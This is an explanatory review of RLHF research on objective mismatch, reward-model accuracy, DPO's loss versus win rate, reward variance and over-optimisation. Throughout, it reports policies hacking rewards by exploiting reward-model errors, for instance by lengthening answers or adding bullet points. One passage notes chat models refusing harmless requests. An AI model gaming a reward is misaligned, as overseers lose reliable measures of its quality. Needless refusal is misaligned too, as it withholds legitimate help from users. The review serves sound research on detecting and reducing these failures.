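Their paper introduced the term, but others had already worked on the problem. Wei and colleagues' review of 46 papers on solutions includes work from 2013 that adjusted a model according to the reward it led to. A later paper, *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021), trains the dynamics model and the policy on one shared objective, which combines the task reward with a penalty for transitions that would be unlikely in the real environment. In environments with some randomness, the best dynamics model for this objective makes rewarding outcomes more likely than they really are,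 which can help the agent explore.

The problem persists. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) used simulated people to train policies for motorway driving and for taking an object from a person's hand. Standard measures of how closely the simulated people resembled real ones did not consistently predict how well the trained policies performed.

### Three links in RLHF

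Lambert and Calandra applied the idea to RLHF in 2023, dividing the process into reward model training, policy training and evaluation of the finished chat model. Developers optimise or measure these separately and assume that success in one carries over to the others. Wei and colleagues describe a similar risk in automated cars. Separate teams may build the part that forecasts traffic and the part that steers, and the car can fail even when each part passes its own test.

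**Reward model and policy.** Developers assume that the policy is improving as long as its score from the reward model is rising. But the reward model only learned to rank pairs of responses, and policy training searches for whatever scores highest, including responses that the reward model scores too highly by mistake. Training large models is often unstable, so teams commonly spend extra compute looking for a run in which reward rises smoothly. Lambert and Calandra think this makes the problem worse by giving the policy more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors. They would judge a reward model by whether its scores agree with later evaluations, even if it is harder to train a policy to a high reward with it.

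**Reward model and evaluation.** The assumption here is that a reward model that ranks held-out comparisons accurately also captures what users will want. Those comparisons usually come from the same labellers and kinds of prompts as the training data, so a reward model could predict them perfectly and still be wrong about users who ask different questions or have different tastes. Lambert calls ranking accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because it stands in for the usefulness of the reward, which stands in for what people want.

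**Policy and evaluation.** Developers also assume that a policy with a higher reward will do better in evaluations, and that the evaluations measure what matters in use. Training can damage abilities that the reward does not cover. Lambert's *Lecture 9* quotes a 2023 report in which the Qwen developers found that DPO improved human preference ratings but lowered benchmark scores. Evaluations can also be flawed, for example when developers choose prompts that suit their own model.

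Lambert and Calandra consider the link between policy and evaluation the smallest source of mismatch but the easiest place to see it, since developers can plot reward and evaluation scores over the same training run. This seems to understate the link's importance, because if the evaluation is wrong, developers have no reliable way to notice that either of the other assumptions has failed.

They advise holding one part fixed while studying another. For example, a team comparing reward models for stable training should keep the same evaluation throughout so it can tell which change made the difference. Companies that retrain reward models on feedback from deployed chat models find this harder, because the policy then affects the data for the next reward model. Such retraining can still correct unwanted behaviour from earlier rounds.

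### What changes without a true reward

In the CartPole experiments, the environment supplied the reward, and only the dynamics model could be wrong. In RLHF, developers train a model of the reward instead of the dynamics. They therefore have no true reward to plot against ranking accuracy, and evaluation adds another source of error.

A control agent also gets corrections that a chat model does not. If its dynamics model wrongly predicts that a push will steady the pole, the agent pushes, the pole falls, and the fall becomes training data. But a chat model whose reward model wrongly gives a poem a high score learns to write more poems like it, and the error lasts until somebody collects new judgements of those poems.

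For the same reason, many remedies from control do not transfer directly to chat models. Some methods in Wei and colleagues' survey train the dynamics model to raise the agent's reward in the real environment. The nearest equivalent for a chat model would be to train the reward model to raise users' satisfaction, which brings back the problem of measuring satisfaction.

Lambert and Calandra suggest that the mismatches in RLHF may arise because human preferences have no formal objective. If so, an experimenter can only compare one imperfect measure with another. A gap between reward and evaluation shows that at least one of them is wrong, but it doesn't show which one.

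### Next-token prediction

The base model also has an objective mismatch, because its developers train it to predict one token at a time but people judge whole answers. Small errors can accumulate. If each token had an independent 1% chance of taking a poem off course, only 13% of 200-token poems would stay on course. Dynamics models have a similar problem when a planner chains many one-step predictions.

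Lambert and Calandra distinguish this problem from the one in RLHF. Developers know they need another test when they use a prediction score, because it isn't meant to measure how helpful a chat model is. In RLHF, they tend to read a rising reward as direct evidence of improvement, which makes a mismatch easier to miss.

### Does DPO remove the problem?

Lambert and Calandra think DPO reduces the mismatch between reward model and policy because it does not use a separate reward model. However, developers still have to choose the comparisons and the evaluation. They also cannot test a separate reward model before training a policy, which can make a failure harder to trace. Lambert's 2023 Interconnects blog post, *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, also raised the possibility that optimising a proxy more directly might itself cause problems.

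Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, show a mismatch within DPO between its loss and the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the policy's response beats one from another model. The win rate depends on how often the policy generates each response, whereas DPO's loss depends on how the policy ranks the pairs in the dataset.

Suppose there are three responses. A is better than B, both are better than C, and the dataset contains only the pair A and B. The reference model writes A and B 40% of the time each and C 20% of the time. Training changes these to 30% for A, 10% for B and 60% for C. With β = 1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.29, because A is now three times as likely as B. If the better response always wins and ties count as half, the win rate against the reference model falls from 50% to 34%, because the policy now writes C, the worst response, most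 of the time.

Experiments suggest that this gap matters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with summaries written by people. For DPO and SLiC, a policy's accuracy at ranking pairs had little or no correlation with its win rate. For IPO, the correlation was weak and disappeared when the researchers compared only models of the same size. Training loss predicted win rate no better. Many runs with a loose limit on divergence performed best after a quarter of the data.

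Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing between saved versions of a model by win rate rather than loss. This resolves the mismatch within DPO, but the win rate is only as reliable as the judgements used to calculate it.

### Similar failures with different causes

Objective mismatch occurs when someone relies on two measures to move together and they don't. Reward misspecification is a fault in the reward that makes it rank some responses differently from the intended objective. Reward hacking is the policy's behaviour when it gains reward through such a fault, and over-optimisation is a stage of training in which more reward brings worse results. Distribution shift is a difference between the responses used to fit a reward model and those it later has to score. These problems often occur together, but three invented cases show how they differ.

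Suppose a reward gives 1 to any goldfish poem good enough for a published anthology and 0 to every other poem, and never makes a mistake. If the policy writes such a poem once in 10,000 attempts and GRPO samples eight poems at a time, more than 99.9% of groups contain only zeros. All the advantages in those groups are zero, so they don't change the policy. The reward is too flat to learn from, even though it is correctly specified and the policy hasn't hacked it.

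Zhang and Ranganath found that, in real training too, a more accurate reward did not guarantee a higher win rate. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two datasets, with four values of β for each, and measured win rates with an "oracle" judge that had also labelled the training comparisons. In one version, the judge also supplied the reward, which was the log odds of a response beating one from the starting model, so the reward's preferences were correct by construction. In all eight settings, this version had a lower win rate than standard RLHF with a learned reward model, which agreed with the judge only 81 to 83% of the time. On Anthropic's dataset with β = 0.1, the win rate was 50% with the judge's reward and 69% with the learned one.

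The form of the reward may explain part of this. Log odds can become very large, and each reward depended on a single sampled opponent, which probably made it noisy. When Zhang and Ranganath used the same judge's win probability as the reward instead, the win rate in that setting was 68%. The results were erratic and no form of reward was best throughout, but they suggest that how easily a policy can learn from a reward matters as well as how accurate the reward is.

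A reward model might score ordinary poems between −3 and 3 but give 100 to one particular string of gibberish. Suppose the reference model would write that string with a probability of 10^−300. With β = 0.1, the formula for the best policy multiplies this probability by e^1000, or about 10^434, so the best policy would write almost nothing else. A real training run would never sample the string, so it would never reinforce it. The reward is badly misspecified, but the error does no harm as long as training never samples the string. Eysenbach and colleagues describe the equivalent in control, where a dynamics model with large errors can still produce a good policy if the errors are in states that the policy never visits.

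Finally, the evaluation can be wrong even when the reward and the policy are good. Suppose a reward model correctly gives higher rewards to short, accurate medical answers, and the policy learns to write them. If the benchmark's judge gives higher scores to long answers, the model's score falls and the developer may discard the better model. A poor benchmark can also overrate a model. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert recalls a paper from April 2024 in which a model with 7 billion parameters appeared to beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval but did not do so in real use.

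Distribution shift and misspecification need different remedies. Rafailov and colleagues distinguish reward models that fail on unfamiliar responses from those that rank even familiar responses wrongly because they have learned an accidental pattern in the labels. Collecting labels for the policy's new responses helps with the first problem, but it will not help much with the second if the new labels contain the same pattern. Distribution shift is also not always harmful. Jiang and colleagues found that training with simulated people who behaved differently from those in the test sometimes produced a better policy, even when the researchers knew exactly how the people in the test would behave.

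Over-optimisation is also easy to confuse with overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert explains that an over-optimised policy earns more reward even on new prompts, but the reward no longer tracks what users want. Testing it on more prompts with the same reward model would therefore not reveal the problem.

### Is this just Goodhart's law?

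Objective mismatch could be seen as another name for Goodhart's law, which is usually given as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart's own version said that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. Rafailov and colleagues note that people often cite the law as a core shortcoming of RLHF.

The objection is right about over-optimisation, where reward and quality rise together until further optimisation raises reward but not quality. It does not cover the anthology reward, which remains a perfect measure after it becomes the target and fails because the policy cannot learn from it. It also does not cover the medical benchmark, which was misleading before anyone optimised for it. The altered CartPole model is a less clear case, but the main problem there is that likelihood, however well optimised,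 leaves out information the planner needs.

Objective mismatch is the broader idea, and the three links give developers specific places to look for a fault. But the concept is so broad that almost any disappointing RLHF run can count as a mismatch somewhere, and it does not predict which runs will fail or how badly.

Lambert and Calandra's paper does not settle that, because it is a position paper and reports no experiments. Its main graph of the mismatch between policy training and evaluation illustrates what developers might see and does not plot data from a real run. Lambert and Calandra argue that RLHF will not reach its potential until researchers solve the problem, but they concede that ChatGPT's success shows that the existing objective works reasonably well. Some of their examples also have other explanations. They cite chat models that refused harmless requests, for instance, but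 in a later lecture Lambert attributes those refusals largely to overcautious development rather than to a limit of RLHF.

The 2020 experiments suggest a better test, which is to train many reward models, record each one's ranking accuracy, train a policy against each, and check whether people prefer the policies trained against the more accurate models.

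## Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better chat model

Developers usually pick a reward model by checking how well it ranks responses that people have already compared. That check is useful only if the reward models that do well on it also train better chat models. Several research groups have tested this by training policies against a range of reward models. They judged the policies with benchmarks and other models instead of people, so the evidence is indirect, but there is much more of it than Lambert and Calandra had when they described the three links in 2023.

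### Measuring ranking accuracy

Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out examples in which a reward model scores the preferred response above the alternatives. If an example has a preferred response y⁺ and K others, the reward model gets it right when

r(y⁺) > the highest of r(y₁), …, r(y_K)

A reward model's accuracy depends only on whether it scores the better response higher. A model that scores the better of two goldfish poems 2.6 and the other 1.4 is as accurate on that pair as one that scores them 1.41 and 1.40.

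According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), ranking accuracy became the standard test largely because it needs only preference labels from people, and nobody has a true numerical reward to compare against. It also takes little compute, since scoring a few thousand stored responses requires much less than training a policy.

The first widely used benchmark of this kind, RewardBench, has become too easy, with good reward models now scoring above 90%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder one, with 1,865 prompts in six domains: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. About 70% of the prompts come from unreleased conversations between people and chat models. In every domain except ties, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores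 25% instead of 50%. A reward model that ranks a pair correctly 90% of the time would pick the right response out of four only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark. The best one averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

The ties domain also tests the gaps between scores. The prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a good reward model should score all of them above any wrong answer without strongly preferring red to green. A model's result in this domain therefore depends partly on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

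Most of the benchmark tests whether a reward model can reject a response with a definite fault. In the topic domain, for example, Malik and colleagues produced the wrong responses by having a model answer a slightly altered prompt. This makes the labels reliable, but the benchmark provides little evidence of how a reward model chooses between two competent poems.

### Selecting responses and training on them

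A reward model can improve a chat model's answers without further training of the chat model. In best-of-n selection, the chat model writes n responses to a prompt and the user receives the one that the reward model scores highest. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way on seven benchmarks, using 16 responses per prompt from one fixed model. The correlation between a reward model's average result on these benchmarks and its score on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, was 0.87.

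That is a strong result, but best-of-n selection is very close to the benchmark's own task of picking the best of several finished responses. Six of the seven benchmarks also use tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths and coding problems, and only AlpacaEval 2 covers open-ended requests.

Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tulu 3, averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before training. The reward models that scored lowest on RewardBench 2 produced worse policies, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, with averages close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved with the same preference data.

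Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores did much worse than this. They had started from a different fine-tuned model than the policy, though both models came from the same Llama base. Results also dropped when a reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks, so the problem is not specific to theirs. They reported the best saved version of each policy. This would hide any decline later in training, so the real differences between reward models may be larger than their results suggest.

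The link looks weaker still when the right answer depends on the user. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,830 pairs of responses that were both good in general but differed in whether they met one person's stated needs. The best reward model they tested reached 75.9% accuracy in its strongest domain. They also used six reward models for best-of-n selection and to train a small policy with PPO. Accuracy on their benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the best-of-n results and 0.37 with the PPO results. Both figures are higher than for earlier personalised benchmarks, and Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark predicts performance well. But with only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Using thousands of test pairs makes each model's accuracy more precise, but it doesn't make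 up for comparing so few models.

### Equal accuracy, opposite results

The clearest failure of ranking accuracy comes from a comparison by Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*. They used two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, as reward models. Each judge reads two responses, writes out its reasoning and then names the better one. The two judges were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks. (The RewardBench 2 figures are higher than those above because Lai and colleagues split each example into three pairs and left out ties.)

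| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Right for the wrong reason, Qwen3-14B | Right for the wrong reason, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

They then trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, against each judge with PPO. For every prompt, the judge compared the policy's response with a reference response from another model. The policy received +1 for a win and −1 otherwise, and also −1 if its response was much longer than the reference. The training reward rose steadily with both judges. The policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving on a set of tests covering conversation, science, mathematics, code and instructions, but the average score of the policy trained against RRM-32B collapsed. A developer would not have foreseen this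 from the benchmark scores or the reward curves. The next section examines why reward can rise while quality falls.

Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to spurious correctness, their term for reaching the right verdict for the wrong reason. In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. One response offers comfort and a short bulleted list of suggestions. The other explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The judge prefers the first response, which is the better one, but does so because it uses bullet points. The verdict on this pair is still right, but in training a policy can earn the same reward by adding bullet points to a cold answer.

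To measure this, they had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and then check whether the judge's explanation named the same deciding factor. The last two columns of the table give the share of correct verdicts that failed this check. Gemini's decisions agreed well with human annotators' decisions, but the comparison covered only 53 examples. The measure is also limited because a pair can have several good reasons for the same verdict, and a judge's written explanation may not be what produced its verdict.

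The proposed remedy, also called R-Align, changes how the judge itself is trained. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a judge a reward of 1 for every correct verdict. R-Align gives 1 only if the verdict is correct and the explanation matches the reference, with another language model checking the match. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B in both ways and then used each version to train the policy:

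| Judge that supplied the reward | Judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Right for the wrong reason | Policy's average on eight tests | Arena-Hard v2 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 53.9 | 26.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 | 51.0 | 64.1 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 | 55.9 | 64.8 |
| Trained with R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 | 60.2 | 67.2 |

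Training on verdicts alone made the judge slightly more accurate but made its reasons worse. R-Align improved both, and its policy had the best average and lost almost none of its ability in competition mathematics. Results were similar with an 8-billion-parameter judge. The policy averaged 59.7 with R-Align and 57.6 with verdict-only training, although the R-Align policy became worse at following precise instructions than it had been at the start. The quality of a judge's reasons does not fully explain how well its policy performs, because the 14-billion-parameter judge trained on verdicts alone had worse reasons than the untrained judge, yet its policy was no worse on average.

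Across the seven judges, accuracy correlated with the policy's average score at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. The share of examples on which a judge gave both the right verdict and the right reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Much of this contrast comes from RRM-32B. Without it, the published HelpSteer3 figures give correlations of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for verdict and reason together. Accuracy was a reasonable guide among closely related judges, but it did not reveal the problem with RRM-32B, which ruined its policy and is the kind of judge a developer most needs to catch.

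### Small and large reward models

In Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* report, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of four sizes on the same 82,000 comparisons. Accuracy on the original RewardBench rose with size, from 92.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 95.2% for the 72-billion-parameter model, which made about 40% fewer errors.

The researchers then used each reward model to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest reward model gave the best Arena-Hard results after a correction for style. It also gave about 3% higher accuracy on AIME 2025, while results on code hardly changed. With the smallest reward model, the policy earned more reward by writing longer answers, and much of its apparent gain on Arena-Hard disappeared after the style correction. Response length stayed much more stable with the largest reward model.

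Training against the smallest reward model also tended to become unstable. Wang and colleagues extended one run from 350 stable steps to 950 by changing how they averaged the loss and compressing each group's scores to between −1 and 1. The last change raised the policy's Arena-Hard score from 48.7 to 50.8 but lowered its style-corrected score from 46.6 to 45.8, so the extra training seems to have mostly improved style. Training against the largest reward model was stable without these changes.

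In this comparison, the more accurate reward model trained a clearly better chat model. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of accuracy from that of size, and Wang and colleagues think that resistance to stylistic tricks mattered more than another point on a benchmark where every model already scores above 90%. High accuracy also did not protect abilities that the reward covered poorly. In their main runs, training against the largest reward model raised Arena-Hard scores by 18 to 20 points but lowered scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, by 12 to 21 points. A later training stage with a verifiable reward more than made up the loss.

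### Accurate scores that are too close together

Ranking accuracy ignores the gaps between scores, but reinforcement learning depends on them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model's scores vary across the responses that the policy actually writes to a prompt:

variance = average of (r(y) − V)², where V is the policy's average reward

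If the variance is low, every response has an advantage close to zero and the policy barely changes. Razin and colleagues prove that the time the policy needs to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long, however accurate the ranking is. The all-or-nothing anthology reward in the previous section has extremely low variance, since nearly every poem the policy writes scores 0.

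Reward variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. A reward model may score competent verse far above gibberish and still give nearly equal scores to any two competent poems. Training with it would improve a weak policy quickly and a good one slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that, for this reason, which of two reward models is better for training can depend on the starting policy. In experiments with public reward models and several small policies, the best reward model for training varied from policy to policy.

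In their main experiment, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, standing in for human preferences. They trained five reward models on its judgements, varying how many of the training comparisons came from the policy's own responses and how many from other models' responses. They also compressed the true reward's scores without changing their order, which produced a reward that was perfectly accurate but had low variance. The table shows three of the five learned reward models, with all scores adjusted to a common overall scale.

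| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the 2.8-billion-parameter policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation with accuracy doesn't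 establish a general rule, because the comparison covered only a handful of rewards, one of which was designed to be accurate but uninformative.

The advantage of a high-variance reward was also temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell. High variance does not make up for poor accuracy. The public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but not the highest true reward.

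### Does normalising the scores solve this?

GRPO seems to avoid this problem because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which keeps the advantages the same size however close together the scores are. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes this division as an adaptive step size that is larger where rewards vary less.

However, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges noise along with real differences. Suppose a reward model scores the four goldfish poems from the first section a hundred times closer together, and each score also contains a random error of about 0.01 from irrelevant details such as a comma. The error would be negligible in the original scores, but here it makes up about 40% of the variance. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves more generally that, with normalised advantages, the minimum error in the estimated update for a prompt is inversely proportional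 to its reward variance, all else being equal.

The noise matters in experiments too. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved the quality and variety of responses when the reward came from a model trained on comparisons, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. *Part I* (2025), a study of training methods for reasoning, also found that training was more stable without the division when the rewards were tightly bunched.

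Razin and colleagues only partly tested whether their result holds for methods that divide by the group's standard deviation, such as GRPO. Their main runs used RLOO, which subtracts a baseline but does not divide by the standard deviation. Their result held when they rescaled each reward model by a different constant, and multiplying all the rewards did not change the trends either. They used GRPO to compare public reward models across policies, but did not use it with the compressed true reward. The claim that low variance slows learning therefore applies most directly to methods without this division. With GRPO, the likelier problem is that the policy learns partly from noise, and the severity of this problem depends on how noisy the reward model is when it compares similar responses.

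### Harmful, benign and helpful errors

Ranking accuracy also counts every misranked pair equally. Shang and colleagues show that the effect of an error depends on which response has the wrong score and how often the policy generates that response.

Each response has a logit, which is the logarithm of its probability up to a constant shared by all responses. In the simplest version of their model, where responses share no features and training uses exact averages, the logit follows the same rule as in Sinha and colleagues' account of lost variety. It changes at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage:

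π(y) · (r(y) − V)

Suppose a policy can write a bad poem worth 0, a mediocre one worth 0.5 or an excellent one worth 1. It starts out writing these with probabilities 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01, so the average reward V is 0.11. The last column shows the case where the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre poem 0, which lowers V to 0.01.

| Poem | True value | Probability | Change in logit, correct scores | Change in logit, mediocre poem scored 0 |
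|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 0.79 | −0.0869 | −0.0079 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.20 | +0.0780 | −0.0020 |
| Excellent | 1 | 0.01 | +0.0089 | +0.0099 |

With correct scores, the mediocre poem's logit grows about nine times as fast as the excellent one's because the policy writes it 20 times as often, even though its advantage is less than half as large. If training continues by the same formula, the excellent poem's probability rises to about 1.4%, then starts to fall once the mediocre poem makes up more than half of the output. By the time the mediocre poem reaches 90%, the excellent one is back below 1%. Almost every response then scores close to the average, so learning nearly stops. Shang and colleagues prove that this slowdown can last arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

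If the mediocre poem is scored 0, only the excellent poem's logit rises. This mistaken score also means that the policy no longer gets credit for replacing bad poems with mediocre ones. In the example, the average true value at first rises about 22 times more slowly than with correct scores. Sampling makes this worse, as it did for the anthology reward, because 92% of groups contain only zeros if GRPO draws eight poems at a time. The error helps only if training is long enough and samples enough responses to find the excellent poem.

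Errors can also have almost no effect. If a response wrongly scores below the policy's current average, training generally makes that response less likely, and the exact score hardly matters unless the response was one of the best. An error is also harmless for a long time if it affects a response that the policy almost never writes, such as the high-scoring string of gibberish in the previous section.

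The familiar harmful error is giving a bad response the highest score, which encourages reward hacking. Shang and colleagues add a less obvious one, which is giving a bad response a middling score. If the policy writes that response much more often than the best one, it can hold the policy back in the same way as the mediocre poem.

To test the idea, researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on prompts with two added instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the policy sometimes learned only that one under the half-point reward but learned both under the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases of unequal difficulty in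 which only the half-point reward worked.

Open-ended text probably falls somewhere in between. The simple formula assumes that making a mediocre poem more likely doesn't make an excellent one more likely, but two poems on the same subject have a lot in common. Shang and colleagues show that a pull towards mediocre responses can be harmless when those responses resemble the best ones. Deliberately underrating decent poems in order to get excellent ones would therefore be risky.

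### Does a better accuracy measure help?

Based on this analysis, Shang and colleagues propose a measure they call harm-aware accuracy, which does not count a misranked example as an error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average reward. Suppose the average is 1.0 and a reward model gives the preferred poem 0.4 and the rejected one 0.7. This is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because training would make both poems less likely anyway. If the scores were 1.4 and 1.7, it would be an error under both measures.

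They trained four policies, each with 13 reward models, and again used ArmoRM as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy, which ignores harmless errors, usually predicted the gain in true reward slightly better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by it usually led to a better policy. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help. Even with these changes, accuracy was an unreliable predictor, since its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative for some policies.

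### What accuracy is good for

Accuracy is most useful when the reward model only has to choose between finished responses. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n selection, because the gaps between scores do not affect which response scores highest. This fits the correlation of 0.87 that Malik and colleagues measured.

Accuracy is more useful for ruling out reward models than for choosing the best one for training. Wang and colleagues found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor policies, but the one with the highest score did not always produce the best policy. Malik and colleagues saw the same pattern with PPO.

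A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on whose responses it is tested on. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the reward model trained on none of the policy's own responses was the most accurate of the five on other models' responses, at 76.2%, and a public benchmark would probably have ranked it first. On the policy's responses, its accuracy was only 58.7%. Reward models like this one trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. A developer can check for the problem before training by sampling responses from the policy, having people compare some of them, and measuring how accurate the reward model's scores are and how far apart they are.

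Accuracy becomes more important the longer training lasts. A less accurate reward model can improve the policy faster over a few passes through the data, but Razin and colleagues found that accurate ones usually reached the same true reward while moving the policy less far from its starting point, which makes side effects less likely.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's recipe, instead of downloading the model itself, to train their own reward model from the same starting model as their policy. Even then, the RRM-32B result is a reason to do a short training run with each of the best candidates and judge the resulting policies with an evaluation that was not used in the reward.

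## Why reward can rise while quality falls

The policy that Lai and colleagues trained against RRM-32B earned increasing reward while its test results collapsed. Part of the explanation is an ordinary statistical effect that applies whenever someone picks the highest of several imperfect scores.

### Selection on error

Suppose a policy writes six goldfish poems, and the reward model's score for each is its true quality plus an error. The errors average zero.

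| Poem | True quality | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | +0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 1.6 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.9 | +1.1 | 2.0 |
| 6 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

If a developer draws only the first three poems and keeps the top scorer, they get poem 2, and error makes up a sixth of its score. Drawing all six gets them poem 5, which is better than the average poem here, whose quality is about 0.57, but more than half of its score is error. Poem 4 is the best of the six, but its negative error keeps it from scoring highest. A high score can come from quality or from a large positive error, and the top scorer usually has some of both. Reinforcement learning gradually selects for both in the same way.

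Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much of a high score is real when quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve:

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × V_quality / (V_quality + V_error)

Here V is variance. If the two variances are equal, half of any extra score reflects higher quality, on average. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the best of 16 responses would score about 2.5 above the average, and its quality would be 1.25 above average. The best of 1,000 would score 4.6 above the average, and its quality would be 2.3 above. As the number of responses grows, error and quality in the top-scoring response rise equally. (Error's share does rise if large errors are more common than equally large differences in quality.) With independent, bell-shaped errors, the selected response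 is less good than its score suggests, but selecting from more responses never lowers quality on average. Quality does fall in experiments, so such errors can't be the whole explanation.

### Measuring the decline

Tracking true quality through training would take a huge number of human comparisons. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded the policy's gold score, which they did not use in the optimisation.

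They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n selection, the divergence follows from the number of samples (strictly, this is an upper limit):

KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

Two formulas fitted the gold reward R, measured from a starting value of 0:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

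In these formulas, α and β are constants fitted to each set of runs, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The first term describes how the reward would grow with perfect scores. The best of n draws from a bell curve is roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, and the divergence is close to log n − 1, so the reward would grow roughly in proportion to d. The second term is the loss from optimising against an imperfect proxy.

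With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen for illustration, best-of-n gives:

| Samples (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

The gold reward peaks at d = α / 2β. Most of the gain comes from the first 16 samples, and the decline after the peak is slow. By this formula, losing the whole gain would take about 24 million samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 samples and tested it on up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold reward well.

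For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The formula fails near the start of training, where its slope is infinite. PPO diverged far more than best-of-n for the same gain or the same loss, so a given divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation for both methods. The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score.

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores, and β shrank smoothly as they grew. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly did better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Policy size mattered less than they expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

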